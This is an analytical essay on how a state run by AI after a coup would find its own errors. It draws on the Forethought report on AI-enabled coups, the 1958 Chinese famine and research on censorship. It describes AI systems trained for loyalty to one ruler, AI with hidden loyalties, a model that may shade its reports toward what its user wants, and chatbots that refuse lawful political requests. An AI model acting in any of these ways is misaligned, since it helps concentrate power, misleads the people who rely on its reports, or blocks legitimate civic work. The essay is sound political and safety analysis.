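# How an AI-run state would find and fix its own mistakes without independent officials

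## How a state finds out that it is wrong

Error correction in government means finding and fixing wrong decisions, rules or figures. Officials do much of this in the course of carrying out orders. For example, a clerk might tell a supervisor that a form requires a certificate nobody issues any more, or an inspector might report that a clinic on the ministry's list closed two years ago. A channel is any route by which such news reaches someone who can act on it, including complaints, court cases and statistical surveys.

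No state yet exists in which a ruler has seized power and replaced the officials with AI systems. Evidence about what would happen to these channels in such a state therefore has to come from autocracies with human staff, agencies that have automated part of their work, and tests of AI systems.

### The scenario

The scenario comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Its premise is that every ruler so far has depended on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order or leak it to the press. One of its examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials of the US Justice Department resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating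 President Nixon.

Davidson gave another example in a 2025 podcast interview (AXRP, episode *46*). Officers in Ghana took power in a coup, but dissatisfaction spread so widely through society that they eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government. Although they could give orders, they needed the cooperation of the people who ran the country day to day.

Sufficiently capable AI would remove that dependence. If software can do the work of a civil servant, a leader can have it trained to put his instructions first, and it will not resign. A Forethought paper describes how this might happen within the law. A popular president orders the whole executive branch to use AI systems that prioritize his directives, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it. After a seizure of power, the ruler could go further and replace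 even his closest allies with AI.

All of this depends on AI far beyond what existed in 2025, when the paper was written, and experts disagreed then about whether and when such systems would arrive. According to the paper, AI systems probably won't be slavishly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. But it warns that this pressure may fail, because leaders want obedient systems and a crisis can cut scrutiny short. It is also hard to write down what a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal.

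The argument treats officials mainly as a check on the ruler, but he also relies on them for much of what he knows. Forethought remarks in a footnote that AI systems will by default have much less context than people and be easier to fool, for instance with false accounts of recent events. The footnote is about a system tricked into obeying an illegal order. The same weakness would also harm the ruler, because a system that accepts a false account of events will pass it on to him.

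There is an older reason why rulers might want to be rid of knowledgeable staff. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty modeled it, and Magazinnik (2020) summarizes their model in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, an MIT lecture course. Government usually pays less than private firms, so officials have little reason to acquire expertise unless it brings them discretion, the freedom to shape policy. Only people who care a great deal about policy want that freedom, so a government gets either clerks who know little and leave soon, or competent officials with strong views of their own. AI systems appear to offer expertise without such views. A large part of the question is whether they would still bring up a mistake nobody had asked about.

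### How far governments have gone

In the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, no government created a department without officials, and a person stayed formally responsible for the outcome. In January 2025 the British government introduced Humphrey, a set of AI tools that help civil servants with jobs such as sorting replies to public consultations. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement and said that it would come to decide on tenders, though the presidential decree left Rama himself answerable for it. An American trial starting in January 2026 brings AI closer to individual decisions. In six states, technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments before Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, pays for them. The agency that runs Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make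 any refusal, but this safeguard depends on how closely the clinician looks, and the companies earn a share of the spending they avert.

### One wrong refusal in two offices

A state has to detect a mistake, find its cause, and correct it by reversing the decision and removing whatever produced it. The invented case that follows shows who does each step.

A warehouse worker applies for help with her rent. In March her employer pays her four months of overdue overtime, which the payroll record shows as a single large sum. The benefit office mistakes this for her normal monthly wage and refuses her claim. The refusal is wrong because the rules count only normal earnings.

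In an office with human staff, a claimant who has been wrongly refused brings her payslips to the counter, and the clerk who reads them spots the error. The clerk mentions the case to a colleague who had a similar one last week, their supervisor asks the payroll team, and someone there works out that one brand of payroll software records back pay as ordinary wages. An appeals officer uses their legal power to reverse the refusal. The ministry then rewrites its instructions to caseworkers and reopens the earlier refusals. Any of these people can fail her. The clerk may be too busy to read the payslips, or the ministry may welcome the money that the refusals save. Even when someone detects an error, it may not be fixed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts automatically, ran for years after the first warnings.

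In an office without staff, an AI system reads the payroll record and writes the refusal. The worker can still tell from her payslips that the decision is wrong, but whether the state finds out depends on how it handles her appeal. If the appeal goes to a second copy of the same system, which checks the same payroll record, that copy will very probably confirm the refusal, and the office's files will record both decisions as correct.

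If the system instead accepts payslips as evidence, it detects the error itself, and it may well find the cause faster than the clerks did. A program can compare every refusal in the country overnight and pick out the cluster that shares one brand of payroll software, but only if someone has given it that task. Two clerks would spot the pattern only if they happened to talk to each other.

The two offices differ most in how they correct mistakes. The system may have permission to reverse one refusal, but changing the rule or paying thousands of old claims takes authority that, in the Forethought scenario, has moved up to one person or a handful. The ruler, or a system following his standing instructions, makes the decision that an appeals officer and a ministry used to make, and he may never hear that a decision is needed.

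### What counts as an error, and who can tell

Any system that sorts cases makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a case it wrongly flags, such as the warehouse worker, if the flag means "not entitled". A false negative is a case it should have flagged but missed, such as a claimant who keeps drawing the benefit while hiding a second income. Tightening the system usually produces fewer false negatives and more false positives.

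A system that judges 95 per cent of claims correctly can still be wrong in most of its refusals when nearly all claimants are entitled. Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them from people who are not entitled, and its system judges 95 per cent of each group correctly. It refuses 1,900 of the 2,000 and wrongly accepts the other 100 (false negatives). It also refuses 4,900 of the 98,000 people who are entitled (false positives). About 72 per cent of its 6,800 refusals are therefore wrong.

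Nobody could work this out from the office's own files, which would list 6,800 refusals and 93,200 approvals with the reasons for each. To score the system, someone has to establish the facts of each case (the ground truth) independently of the system's output. For the warehouse worker, that means checking her payslips or phoning her employer. Comparing the refusal with the payroll record would only show that the system had read the record correctly, because the system has already relied on it.

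This is why a check has to be independent of what it checks, in both its errors and its incentives. If all 4,900 wrong refusals go to a reviewer who works from fresh evidence and wrongly upholds one in ten, about 490 remain. If they go to a copy of the original system with the original data, nearly all 4,900 remain, however often the review is repeated, and the agreement between the two systems is no evidence that either is right. Incentives can spoil a check just as thoroughly, since a reviewer who loses his job if too many refusals are overturned has a good reason to uphold them.

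Forethought describes the same problem in AI development. If one AI project were far ahead of all others, only that project would have the skill to examine its systems for hidden loyalties, and the AI systems it used to do so might share those loyalties. Forethought would prefer several projects of similar strength, whose systems could monitor each other. That helps only to the extent that the systems fail in different ways.

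### Patrols and alarms

Checks also differ in who starts them. The standard distinction comes from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), an article on how the American Congress oversees government agencies. In a "police patrol", the overseer inspects on its own initiative. Congress reads an agency's documents, commissions studies, sends people into the field and holds hearings, all of which take time and money. In a "fire alarm", the people affected do the watching. Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, makes it easier for them to organise, and waits for someone to complain.

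In Magazinnik's account of the argument, legislators will prefer alarms because they want to be re-elected. Alarms direct them to problems their voters care about, which they can take credit for fixing, while others do the monitoring. A Congress that holds few inspections may therefore still be controlling its agencies. Magazinnik also presents Rachel Potter's objection that agencies move first and can use procedure to protect the policies they favour. Ten years after the original article, Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, still described a divided field, in which some scholars thought that expert officials would systematically mislead legislators and others trusted oversight to prevent it.

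In the benefit office, alarms and patrols find different mistakes. The 4,900 people whom the system wrongly refuses have good reason to complain, but the 100 whom it wrongly pays have none, so a state that relied on alarms alone would learn almost nothing about wrongful payments. A patrol can find both kinds of error. If inspectors drew 500 decisions at random and investigated each from scratch, they would expect to find about 25 errors, nearly all of them wrongful refusals. Only about one in every 930 approvals is wrong, so the inspectors would need to look at many thousands of files to learn much about wrongful payments.

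Reading documents accounts for much of the cost of routine inspections. AI systems can read cheaply, so a ruler with an AI workforce could have every file inspected every night. But checking whether a file is accurate can require work outside the office, such as visiting an employer, and that would cost as much as before, at least until robots can do it. And if the inspecting system is a copy of the one that made the decisions, it will make the same mistakes and so miss them.

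A seizure of power does more damage to alarms. They work only if citizens can get information, find a court that will hear them and organise without fear. What Davidson, on AXRP, calls an executive coup usually includes filling the judiciary with loyalists. McCubbins and Schwartz's legislators also had a reason to respond to alarms, because they faced another election. A ruler who no longer faces one would need some other reason to build alarms and listen to them.

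### Government as steering

Twenty years before the article on patrols and alarms, the political scientist Karl Deutsch proposed a broader view in *The nerves of government* (1963). He borrowed from cybernetics, the study of systems that adjust themselves by the results of their own actions. Its name comes from the Greek word for steering a ship. A helmsman turns the wheel, sees where the bow points and turns it again. Deutsch described government as a network that carries messages and stays on course only if the people who decide learn what their decisions have done. Seibel (2012), in *Berechnendes Regieren*, an essay on the book, calls this a paradigm shift in the long history of describing politics through technology, three centuries after Thomas Hobbes founded modern political thought on geometry and mechanics.

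Deutsch named four quantities that decide how well a system steers. Load is how much and how fast its surroundings change, lag is the delay before it responds to new information, gain is the size of each response, and lead is how far ahead it can predict. An automated benefit system might cut the lag from months to hours. Its gain would be very large, because one change to its instructions, even a mistaken one, would affect every case in the country at once. In a human ministry, some clerks would apply a foolish new rule slowly or ask whether it was meant, though such friction would also delay good rules.

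The book also describes power, in one sense, as not having to learn. The officers in Ghana could not avoid learning for long, because the country stopped cooperating and they could not govern without it. A ruler whose workforce cannot stop cooperating would have neither that warning nor that limit on his power, and could go on being wrong for as long as his resources lasted.

Deutsch particularly valued what he called the middle level of command, the people close enough to ordinary soldiers or citizens to know their conditions and close enough to the top to report them. In the Forethought scenario, AI systems do that job.

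## How reports are distorted on their way up a hierarchy

Deutsch's middle level usually has several layers. In a large state, villages report to a county, counties to a province and provinces to a ministry, and at each step an official combines many reports into one. He may leave out something that matters (loss) or shift a figure in a direction that suits him (bias).

### Loss and bias

If each layer passes on a share *a* of what matters in the reports it receives, the top receives *a*ⁿ after *n* layers, because no layer can pass on what the one below it left out. If every layer passes on 90 per cent, 48 per cent (0.9⁷) is left after seven layers. This can happen without dishonesty. In experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, people redrew a picture, each working from the previous copy, and after eighteen copies an owl had become a recognisable cat.

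The economist Oliver Williamson used Bartlett's results in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He argued that reports lose content on the way up and orders lose it on the way down, so each added layer weakens control. Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), made similar arguments about government.

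Cutting layers helps less than one might expect. An organisation with a million people at the bottom needs six steps if each manager supervises ten people, and nine if each supervises five. If each step passes on 90 per cent of what matters, 53 per cent reaches the top of the flatter organisation and 39 per cent reaches the top of the taller one. But a manager with ten subordinates has less time for each, so he will probably pass on less than 90 per cent.

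Bias compounds in the same way. If a harvest figure passes through six layers and each adds 10 per cent, the ruler receives 1.1⁶ times the true figure, an overstatement of 77 per cent. Each official has told only a small lie and may not know that the others have too. A ruler who knew that each layer added 10 per cent could divide by 1.77 to recover the true harvest, but no calculation can recover a fact that an official left out.

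Downs suggested that a ruler could give two agencies overlapping responsibilities and compare their reports, bypass the layers and talk to people at the bottom, or adjust each report for the reporter's known bias. Comparing reports fails if both agencies have the same reason to exaggerate. Adjusting for bias can't recover information that was left out, and it works only if the ruler knows roughly how much each reporter exaggerates.

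### The harvest of 1958

The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China rapidly, began in 1958 and led to a famine that killed between 16 and 30 million people. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a preliminary draft by Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), attributes much of the delay in famine relief to false reports. Mao had promoted enthusiasts and punished doubters, and local officials competed to please him. In June 1958, officials of one commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare. By September, a claimed rice yield in Guangdong had reached about 450 tonnes a hectare, which is impossible.

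The leadership knew that officials were exaggerating. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao an estimate of the national harvest that allowed for this. Tan put the harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million in the worst case. A later recalculation gave about 200 million.

Tan's discount was far too small, but even the right average discount would have misled him about individual provinces. For the 22 provinces that Fan and colleagues list, the claims add up to about 417 million tonnes and the real harvests to about 186 million, a ratio of roughly 2.25. Dividing every claim by 2.25 gives the right total and the wrong provinces:

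| Province | Claimed harvest (million tonnes) | Real harvest (million tonnes) | Claim divided by 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 22.2 |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 15.6 |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Jilin, the most honest province on the list, would appear to have half the grain it had, while Shandong would still appear to have almost twice as much as it had. An official in Jilin who saw this would have good reason to inflate his next report.

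Procurement, the grain that the state bought from peasants at prices it fixed, came to depend on claimed harvests. From 1955 to 1957 each area had a fixed quota based on its usual yield. In 1958 the government switched to estimates of the coming harvest, just as those estimates became unrealistic. In 1959 the harvest fell by 15 per cent, but procurement rose (by 10 or 14.5 per cent; Fan and colleagues give both figures). Net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s. Mao had worried about what to do with the surplus and proposed planting less, so the area sown with grain shrank by about 10 per cent.

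Little else could have corrected the false reports. The state had closed private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage, and the newspapers were celebrating record yields. The national statistics bureau had no field offices and depended on local bureaus that local leaders controlled. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever figures would please their leaders, but to keep the real ones in case Beijing asked for them later.

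### Who knew about the famine

No record shows directly what central and provincial officials each believed, so Fan and colleagues inferred it from what each group did with grain. The central government decided how much grain left each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to villages short of food. The study compares both amounts with the severity of the famine in each province, using data for 1954 to 1966 and four measures of severity, including the fall in the harvest and deaths above the normal rate.

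In 1954, a year of severe floods, the government took about 0.28 tonnes less grain out of a province for every tonne by which its harvest fell short of the 1955–57 average. In 1959 it made almost no such reduction, and the provinces with the most excess deaths sent out more grain than usual. Transfers did not fall again until 1961 in provinces where the harvest had failed. Provincial officials had already responded in 1959, when they sold about 0.15 tonnes more back to villages for every tonne of shortfall. In 14 of the study's 16 estimates for 1959 and 1960, more grain went back to villages in harder-hit provinces.

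This is good evidence that provincial officials knew, but weaker evidence that Beijing did not, because the second conclusion assumes that Beijing would have helped if it had known. Fan and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that the government had sent relief after earlier floods, that Mao's party depended on the peasants, and that Mao reversed most of his policies in 1961. But Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, concludes from Chinese state archives that the failure of the Great Leap was quickly evident and that people in power deliberately ignored it. When a few local officials reported grain shortages to Beijing in 1959, it told them to find solutions themselves. Months later they reported that the problem was under control, although it had become worse. Beijing may therefore have known that there was hunger without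 knowing how much, and it made little effort to find out.

When Mao did want accurate information, he bypassed the hierarchy. In October 1960 he learned of the disaster in Xinyang, a prefecture where at least a million people had died between autumn 1959 and spring 1960. He sent senior colleagues to the provinces and asked his own bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home area in Hunan in early 1961 and came back convinced of how bad conditions were. The leaders had learned little from earlier inspection tours because local officials had staged them.

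### Quotas that could not bend

In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared emphasize the role of procurement itself. They found that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive, and that regions with more food per person had higher death rates, the reverse of the usual pattern. They explain this with a model of a planned economy in which the government cannot easily collect new information or respond to it when harvests fall.

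An example with invented numbers shows how a fixed quota can produce this reversal. Two provinces of equal population each need 100 units of grain. In a normal year one harvests 200 and the other 120. The state takes 90 from the more productive province and 10 from the other, leaving each with 110. Then both harvests fall by a fifth, to 160 and 96, and the quotas stay the same. Even if every official reports the harvest truthfully, the more productive province is left with 70 units and the other with 86. Both go hungry, and the more productive one suffers more, although together they have grown more than enough to feed themselves.

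Fan and colleagues reply that the procurement system was flexible. Procurement followed provincial harvests in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, and in 1954 the government cut flooded Hubei's procurement from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent grain in. They argue that quotas became rigid in those two years only because Beijing had the wrong figures. The flood years are an imperfect test of this, because after a regional flood the state can take more from other provinces, as it did in 1954. Meng and colleagues are concerned with a fall in production across the whole country, when the state has far less scope to do this.

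The two explanations overlap, since a government with poor information will also respond badly, but they call for different repairs. A system that recalculated every quota overnight would have saved lives if rigid quotas did the damage, but if false reports did it, the system would have made matters worse for as long as it relied on claimed harvests. The change of 1958 made quotas more responsive to inflated harvest claims, which in Deutsch's terms raised the gain on a false signal.

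### Advisers who cannot take back a lie

Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, offers a mathematical model of how such distortion develops over time. The ruler has a plan, such as a target for steel. The variable *v* is the distance between the country's real position and the plan, and *e* is the part of that distance which the advisers conceal, so the ruler sees only *v* − *e*. He corrects in proportion to what he sees, while random shocks such as bad weather keep pushing the country off course:

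d*v* = −α(*v* − *e*) d*t* + σ d*W*

Here α is the strength of his correction and the last term stands for the shocks. Suppose the plan calls for 100 units of steel and the country makes 80, so *v* is −20. The advisers hide 15 of the missing 20, so the ruler sees a gap of 5 and raises output until the reported gap closes. He stops at 85 units, which the advisers report as 100.

The crucial assumption is that the concealed part never shrinks. If an adviser suddenly became more honest, the country would appear to have deteriorated overnight, and he could hardly explain this by admitting that last year's figures were false. Under this assumption, the ruler controls the country well for a few months to a year. Its condition then declines over many years while he still thinks his government is doing a reasonable job. Putkaradze also considers a more competent adviser, who withdraws small lies when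 the country is close to its plan and hides the change among ordinary fluctuations. Such advisers make the system more stable, but rulers who choose advisers partly for their loyalty may not get many of them.

The paper matches the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. The model can reproduce such a series, but the match cannot show that lying advisers caused it, because forced collectivisation in those years would have disrupted farming even if every report had been true.

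### Hayek's argument and the AI reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a more general reason to doubt that a central authority can know enough. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) he argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances known only to people on the spot, such as a ship about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot include this knowledge, because compiling them means ignoring differences between cases. Market prices avoid this problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economise without having to be told why.

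In a 2025 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig say that AI weakens Hayek's argument. AI can turn know-how that used to stay in a person's head into data that others can use, and it can process far more information than any human planner. Both changes favour moving decisions to the centre.

AI could reduce this distortion in several ways. A system that read every village's return directly would bypass the layers between the village and the ruler. In the example of six layers adding 10 per cent each, removing five would cut the overstatement from 77 per cent to 10. The system could also keep the raw records, so that a ruler who doubted a total could trace it back to the villages. It has no post to lose, and a new version need not defend last year's figure. This removes the reason for Putkaradze's ratchet, though a model may still shade its reports towards what its user seems to want. Even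 a crude check against past yields would have rejected the report of 450 tonnes of rice a hectare.

Less extravagant lies would be harder to catch. In 1958 village officials were the first to inflate the harvest figures, and a system that reads every return reads the false ones too. Replacing the officials would not solve this, because someone still has to report how much grain is in the barn. An official may overstate the harvest to win promotion, and a farmer may understate it to lower his quota. The system can compare neighbouring villages and flag outliers, but it will find little wrong if they have all exaggerated by a similar amount. Satellites and other sensors could help, since they do not depend on anyone's account.

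Hayek's point about unwritten knowledge also still partly holds. An AI system can interview a farmer and record what he knows about a field that floods in wet springs, but only if it has reason to ask and the farmer is willing to answer. People share such knowledge more readily when they expect to gain from it than when they expect a higher quota.

A ruler cannot read a million reports, even if an AI system can, so someone or something must still summarise them. Suppose that each report runs to 500 words and that the system can take in 500,000 words at once. It reads the reports in 1,000 batches, writes a 500-word summary of each batch, and then summarises the summaries. If each of these two layers keeps 90 per cent of what matters, 81 per cent reaches the ruler, compared with 53 per cent after six human layers with the same rate of loss.

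But 90 per cent may be too generous for the most important news. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, training a statistical model for good average results means accepting worse results in rare situations. The model is likely to do badly on small groups, people whom the training data represent poorly and anything truly new, and its output may not show that it is unreliable in these cases. Early reports of a famine are both rare and new. In 1958 the hunger was confined to some areas, so a summary of that year's returns could have been accurate about most of the country while leaving out the hunger. Human clerks also drop unusual cases, but, unlike copies of one model, they will not all drop the same ones. Because the raw records survive, the ruler could order a search for whatever the summaries omitted, but only if he suspected an omission.

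The Chinese case also shows a risk of removing the layers altogether. Provincial officials misreported their granary stocks partly so that they could feed people without telling Beijing. They risked punishment for this relief, which was far too small. An AI system that tracked every sack of grain would have revealed the famine sooner, but it would also have revealed the relief, and a ruler who still believed in the record harvest could have stopped that relief.

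## What fear and censorship do to a ruler's information

Even a ruler who could read every village's report would know only what people were willing to say. The officials of 1958 lied to please their superiors. Under a repressive government, ordinary people have a simpler reason to lie, because the police may come for them if they complain honestly.

In late 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's Communist leader, condemned unrest in the city of Timișoara from a balcony in Bucharest. Party officials had gathered a crowd, and crowds had cheered him in the same square before. This time people jeered, a video shows his shock, and he and his wife were dead within four days.

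### Wintrobe's dilemma

In a 1998 book, the economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the "dictator's dilemma". The more a ruler threatens his subjects, the more afraid they are to say or do anything that might displease him. He therefore knows less about what they really think and has more reason to feel insecure. Wintrobe concluded that a dictator has more to fear as his power grows.

Another economist, Timur Kuran, calls this behaviour preference falsification. People publicly support a government they privately dislike because they fear the consequences of honesty. This deceives other citizens as well as the ruler. Suppose 70 per cent of people want him gone but only 5 per cent would say so. He sees 95 per cent support, and so does each of his silent opponents, who assumes that protest would be hopeless. If an incident brings a few of them into the street, the others discover how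 many people agree with them, and a government that seemed secure may fall within days.

Fear does a different kind of damage from distortion by layers of officials. When an official inflates a harvest figure, the true one may survive in a village ledger, but a farmer who never tells anyone he is angry leaves no record to check.

### When a ruler can live without knowing

Repression also benefits the ruler directly, because a large security force makes it easier to stop a revolt. In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, since published in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) use a formal model to weigh this benefit against the loss of information.

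The model has two players, a ruler and an opposition. Neither knows whether the ruler is popular, but both know the probability *p* that he is. Both then see a public sign of his popularity, such as the mood of a crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability *q*, which rises with repression. The ruler next decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising guarantees his survival, at a cost that falls as repression rises. Finally, the opposition decides whether to challenge him, which also has a cost. The opposition wins only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised.

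If the crowd jeers, everyone knows that the ruler is unpopular, so he mobilises. If it cheers, the probability that he is really popular is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose *p* is 40 per cent and the opposition would lose 30 per cent of what power is worth to it by mounting a challenge. It will then challenge a ruler who is cheered but has not mobilised only if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that he is unpopular.

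| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler gets cheers | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | Cost of mobilising (share of the value of power) | What happens after cheers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 87% | 90% | The ruler does nothing and the opposition stays at home |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 50% | The ruler does nothing, the opposition challenges, and he falls 43% of the time |
| High | 90% | 43% | 10% | The ruler mobilises every time and survives |

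The ruler faces no dilemma when repression is low, because the cheers are probably sincere and the opposition knows it. With more repression, he must decide whether to pay for forces without knowing if he needs them. Ceaușescu's case resembles the moderate row of the table. But Wintrobe's conclusion does not follow in general, because the most repressive ruler in the table knows least about his popularity yet is quite safe.

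A ruler in the moderate row can improve his odds by holding an election that he manages but does not fully control. He might, for example, choose which opponents may stand or which cities observers may visit. In this example, his best election is one he always wins if he is popular and wins 57 per cent of the time if he is not. Victory is then just credible enough to keep the opposition at home, and his chance of survival rises from 57 to 82 per cent. Gehlbach and colleagues find that being able to hold such an election can lead a ruler to choose more repression if a repressive state is neither too easy nor too hard to build. If it is easy to build, he may choose less.

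Such an election does little to help a ruler find mistakes. It works by changing what the opposition believes, and the ruler has to decide whether to mobilise before he sees the result. In the model, he also uses information only to stay in power. The ruler in the bottom row would have no way to learn that a province was starving, or any reason to care.

In the model, repression both silences people and makes mobilising cheap. AI could separate these effects, since a security force of obedient machines might be cheap to deploy even where people still spoke fairly freely. If the cost of mobilising in the moderate row fell from 50 to 10 per cent, that ruler would also mobilise every time. He would be safe without knowing what people thought, so he would lose one of his strongest reasons to find out.

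### Training a censor on censored speech

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI would not solve the ruler's information problem. They were replying to the historian Yuval Harari, who had argued in 2018 that the concentration of information, a weakness of dictatorships in the twentieth century, might become their decisive advantage in the twenty-first. As Farrell summarises the reply in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), officials manipulate any figure that affects their careers, and machine learning cannot fix that political problem. Machine learning also adds a new problem, because a biased model can produce the data that seem to confirm its bias.

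Suppose two districts are equally discontented, but police happened to arrest 60 people in one last year and 40 in the other. A model that predicts unrest from arrests sends every extra patrol to the first district. The patrols make more arrests there, so next year's data show a wider gap, and the second district looks calm whatever its people think. The same thing can happen in a democracy, but far more people there, such as journalists and defence lawyers, can safely point it out than in a dictatorship. Farrell describes the essay's claims as plausible rather than proven.

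The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a related idea. Repression teaches people to censor themselves, so their posts contain less information about what they think, and an AI system that learns from those posts will be worse at recognising dissent. Yang called this the "digital dictator's dilemma" in a 2023 draft and the "authoritarian data problem" in the later version, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

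Yang began by scoring 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company, which closely approximated the tools that the censors use. The AI censored less accurately when there had been more repression beforehand, and the loss of accuracy was greater during political crises. His explanation is that people reveal their true preferences in a crisis, so the system has to judge things that people were afraid to write during its training.

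He then tried the usual remedy, more data, but it barely helped. A rough calculation shows why. If one in a thousand freely written posts contained a certain criticism, a million posts would supply a thousand examples. If fear cut that rate to one in a million, it would take a billion posts to collect as many, and if people stopped writing the criticism altogether, no number of posts would be enough. Posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved the system's accuracy considerably. They are an imperfect substitute, since people abroad talk differently from how people in China would without censorship.

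The experiment measured how well AI censors, which is an indirect but fairly close measure of what the ruler knows, since a system that fails to recognise discontent will also undercount it. It is less clear how much of the result applies to newer systems. A large language model trained on uncensored text from around the world already has something like the remedy that worked for Yang. It should recognise many angry posts that the company's model missed, and perhaps many of the homophones and puns Chinese users use to disguise criticism, though the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that they keep inventing new ones. But no such model can count the people in a province who are angry and write nothing.

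The remedy also requires free speech somewhere else, so a ruler who seized power in a country that produced much of the world's uncensored text would cut off much of his own supply.

### Models that will not discuss the subject

Censorship can also affect which requests a model will help with. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (September 2026) tested ten language models, most from American and Chinese companies. They requested help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. They also varied whether a request supported or opposed the government, and whether it asked for help organising other people or only expressing an opinion.

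The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a request when it concerned China. They reacted more strongly to organising than to criticism, even when the organising was a peaceful campaign in support of the government. That matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. This selectivity helps a government because it can learn what is going wrong from the criticism that remains.

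The models were less selective and also refused some requests for criticism that involved no organising, although they could tell criticism from organising when asked to classify requests. Liu and colleagues think a company has good reason to refuse too much, since it can be punished for allowing a forbidden answer and gains nothing from the information that criticism would give the state.

A broader comparison gave weaker results. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. But with only eight models, randomly relabelling them produced a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time (*p* = 0.243). Leaving out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, removed the difference. The design also can't show whether Chinese regulation caused the refusals.

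The study tested chatbots answering members of the public, not models reporting bad news to a ministry. The findings matter most for a state in which citizens deal with the government through AI. A model that refuses to help someone write a criticism of a local policy blocks the complaint before any official can see it, and unlike a deleted post, the refusal leaves no public trace. Models that anyone can download and run also treated requests about China differently from requests about other places, so a ministry that installed one on its own computers might inherit the restriction without having asked for it. Nobody has tested whether such a model would also leave forbidden subjects out of its summaries.

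### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that surveillance systems would mislead rulers even if the technology worked well. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. As in the benefit office, lowering the threshold misses fewer real opponents but angers more innocent people. They call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that the Chinese government swings between low and high thresholds, tightening before sensitive dates and loosening suddenly when anger builds, as it did when it abandoned its zero-Covid policy in 2022.

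The rarity that made most of the benefit office's refusals wrong is a much bigger problem here. If ten people in a million are threats, a system that correctly judges 99 per cent of threats and 99 per cent of everyone else will flag, on average, 9.9 of the ten threats and about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flag in a thousand is right. The authorities can ignore the list, in which case they have wasted their money, or investigate everyone on it. If human analysts check each alert, the work piles up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive.

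Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, and that better AI will therefore not remove the dilemma. The rarity of threats is a fact about the population, but the 99 per cent is an assumption about the system, and the result is very sensitive to it:

| Accuracy for both groups | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
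| 99% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 9% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 50% |

A ruler must still choose a threshold at every level of accuracy, so they are right that the dilemma never quite disappears, but it may become small enough for a ruler to live with. Nobody knows whether a system could predict rebellion with 99.999 per cent accuracy. One reason to doubt it is that many people do not know in advance whether they would join a revolt.

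Repeated checks can also shorten the list. A second test, also 99 per cent accurate, would cut the 10,000 innocent people to 100, and a third would cut them to one, while the three together would still catch an average of 9.7 of the ten threats. As with the benefit office's appeals, this works only if the tests make independent mistakes. A harmless man with a brother in exile will fail every test that treats exiled relatives as suspicious.

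The harm done by a false alarm also depends on what happens next. If a flag leads to arrest, thousands of families learn that obedience does not protect them. If it only prompts an AI system to look more closely, it does the ruler little harm, and human analysts no longer have a backlog. Surveillance can help a government keep order. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that purchases of facial-recognition AI by local governments in China reduced later unrest. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people whom the state already suspects. But when surveillance prevents a protest, the ruler also loses the information that the protest would have provided.

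### Better AI and dishonest data

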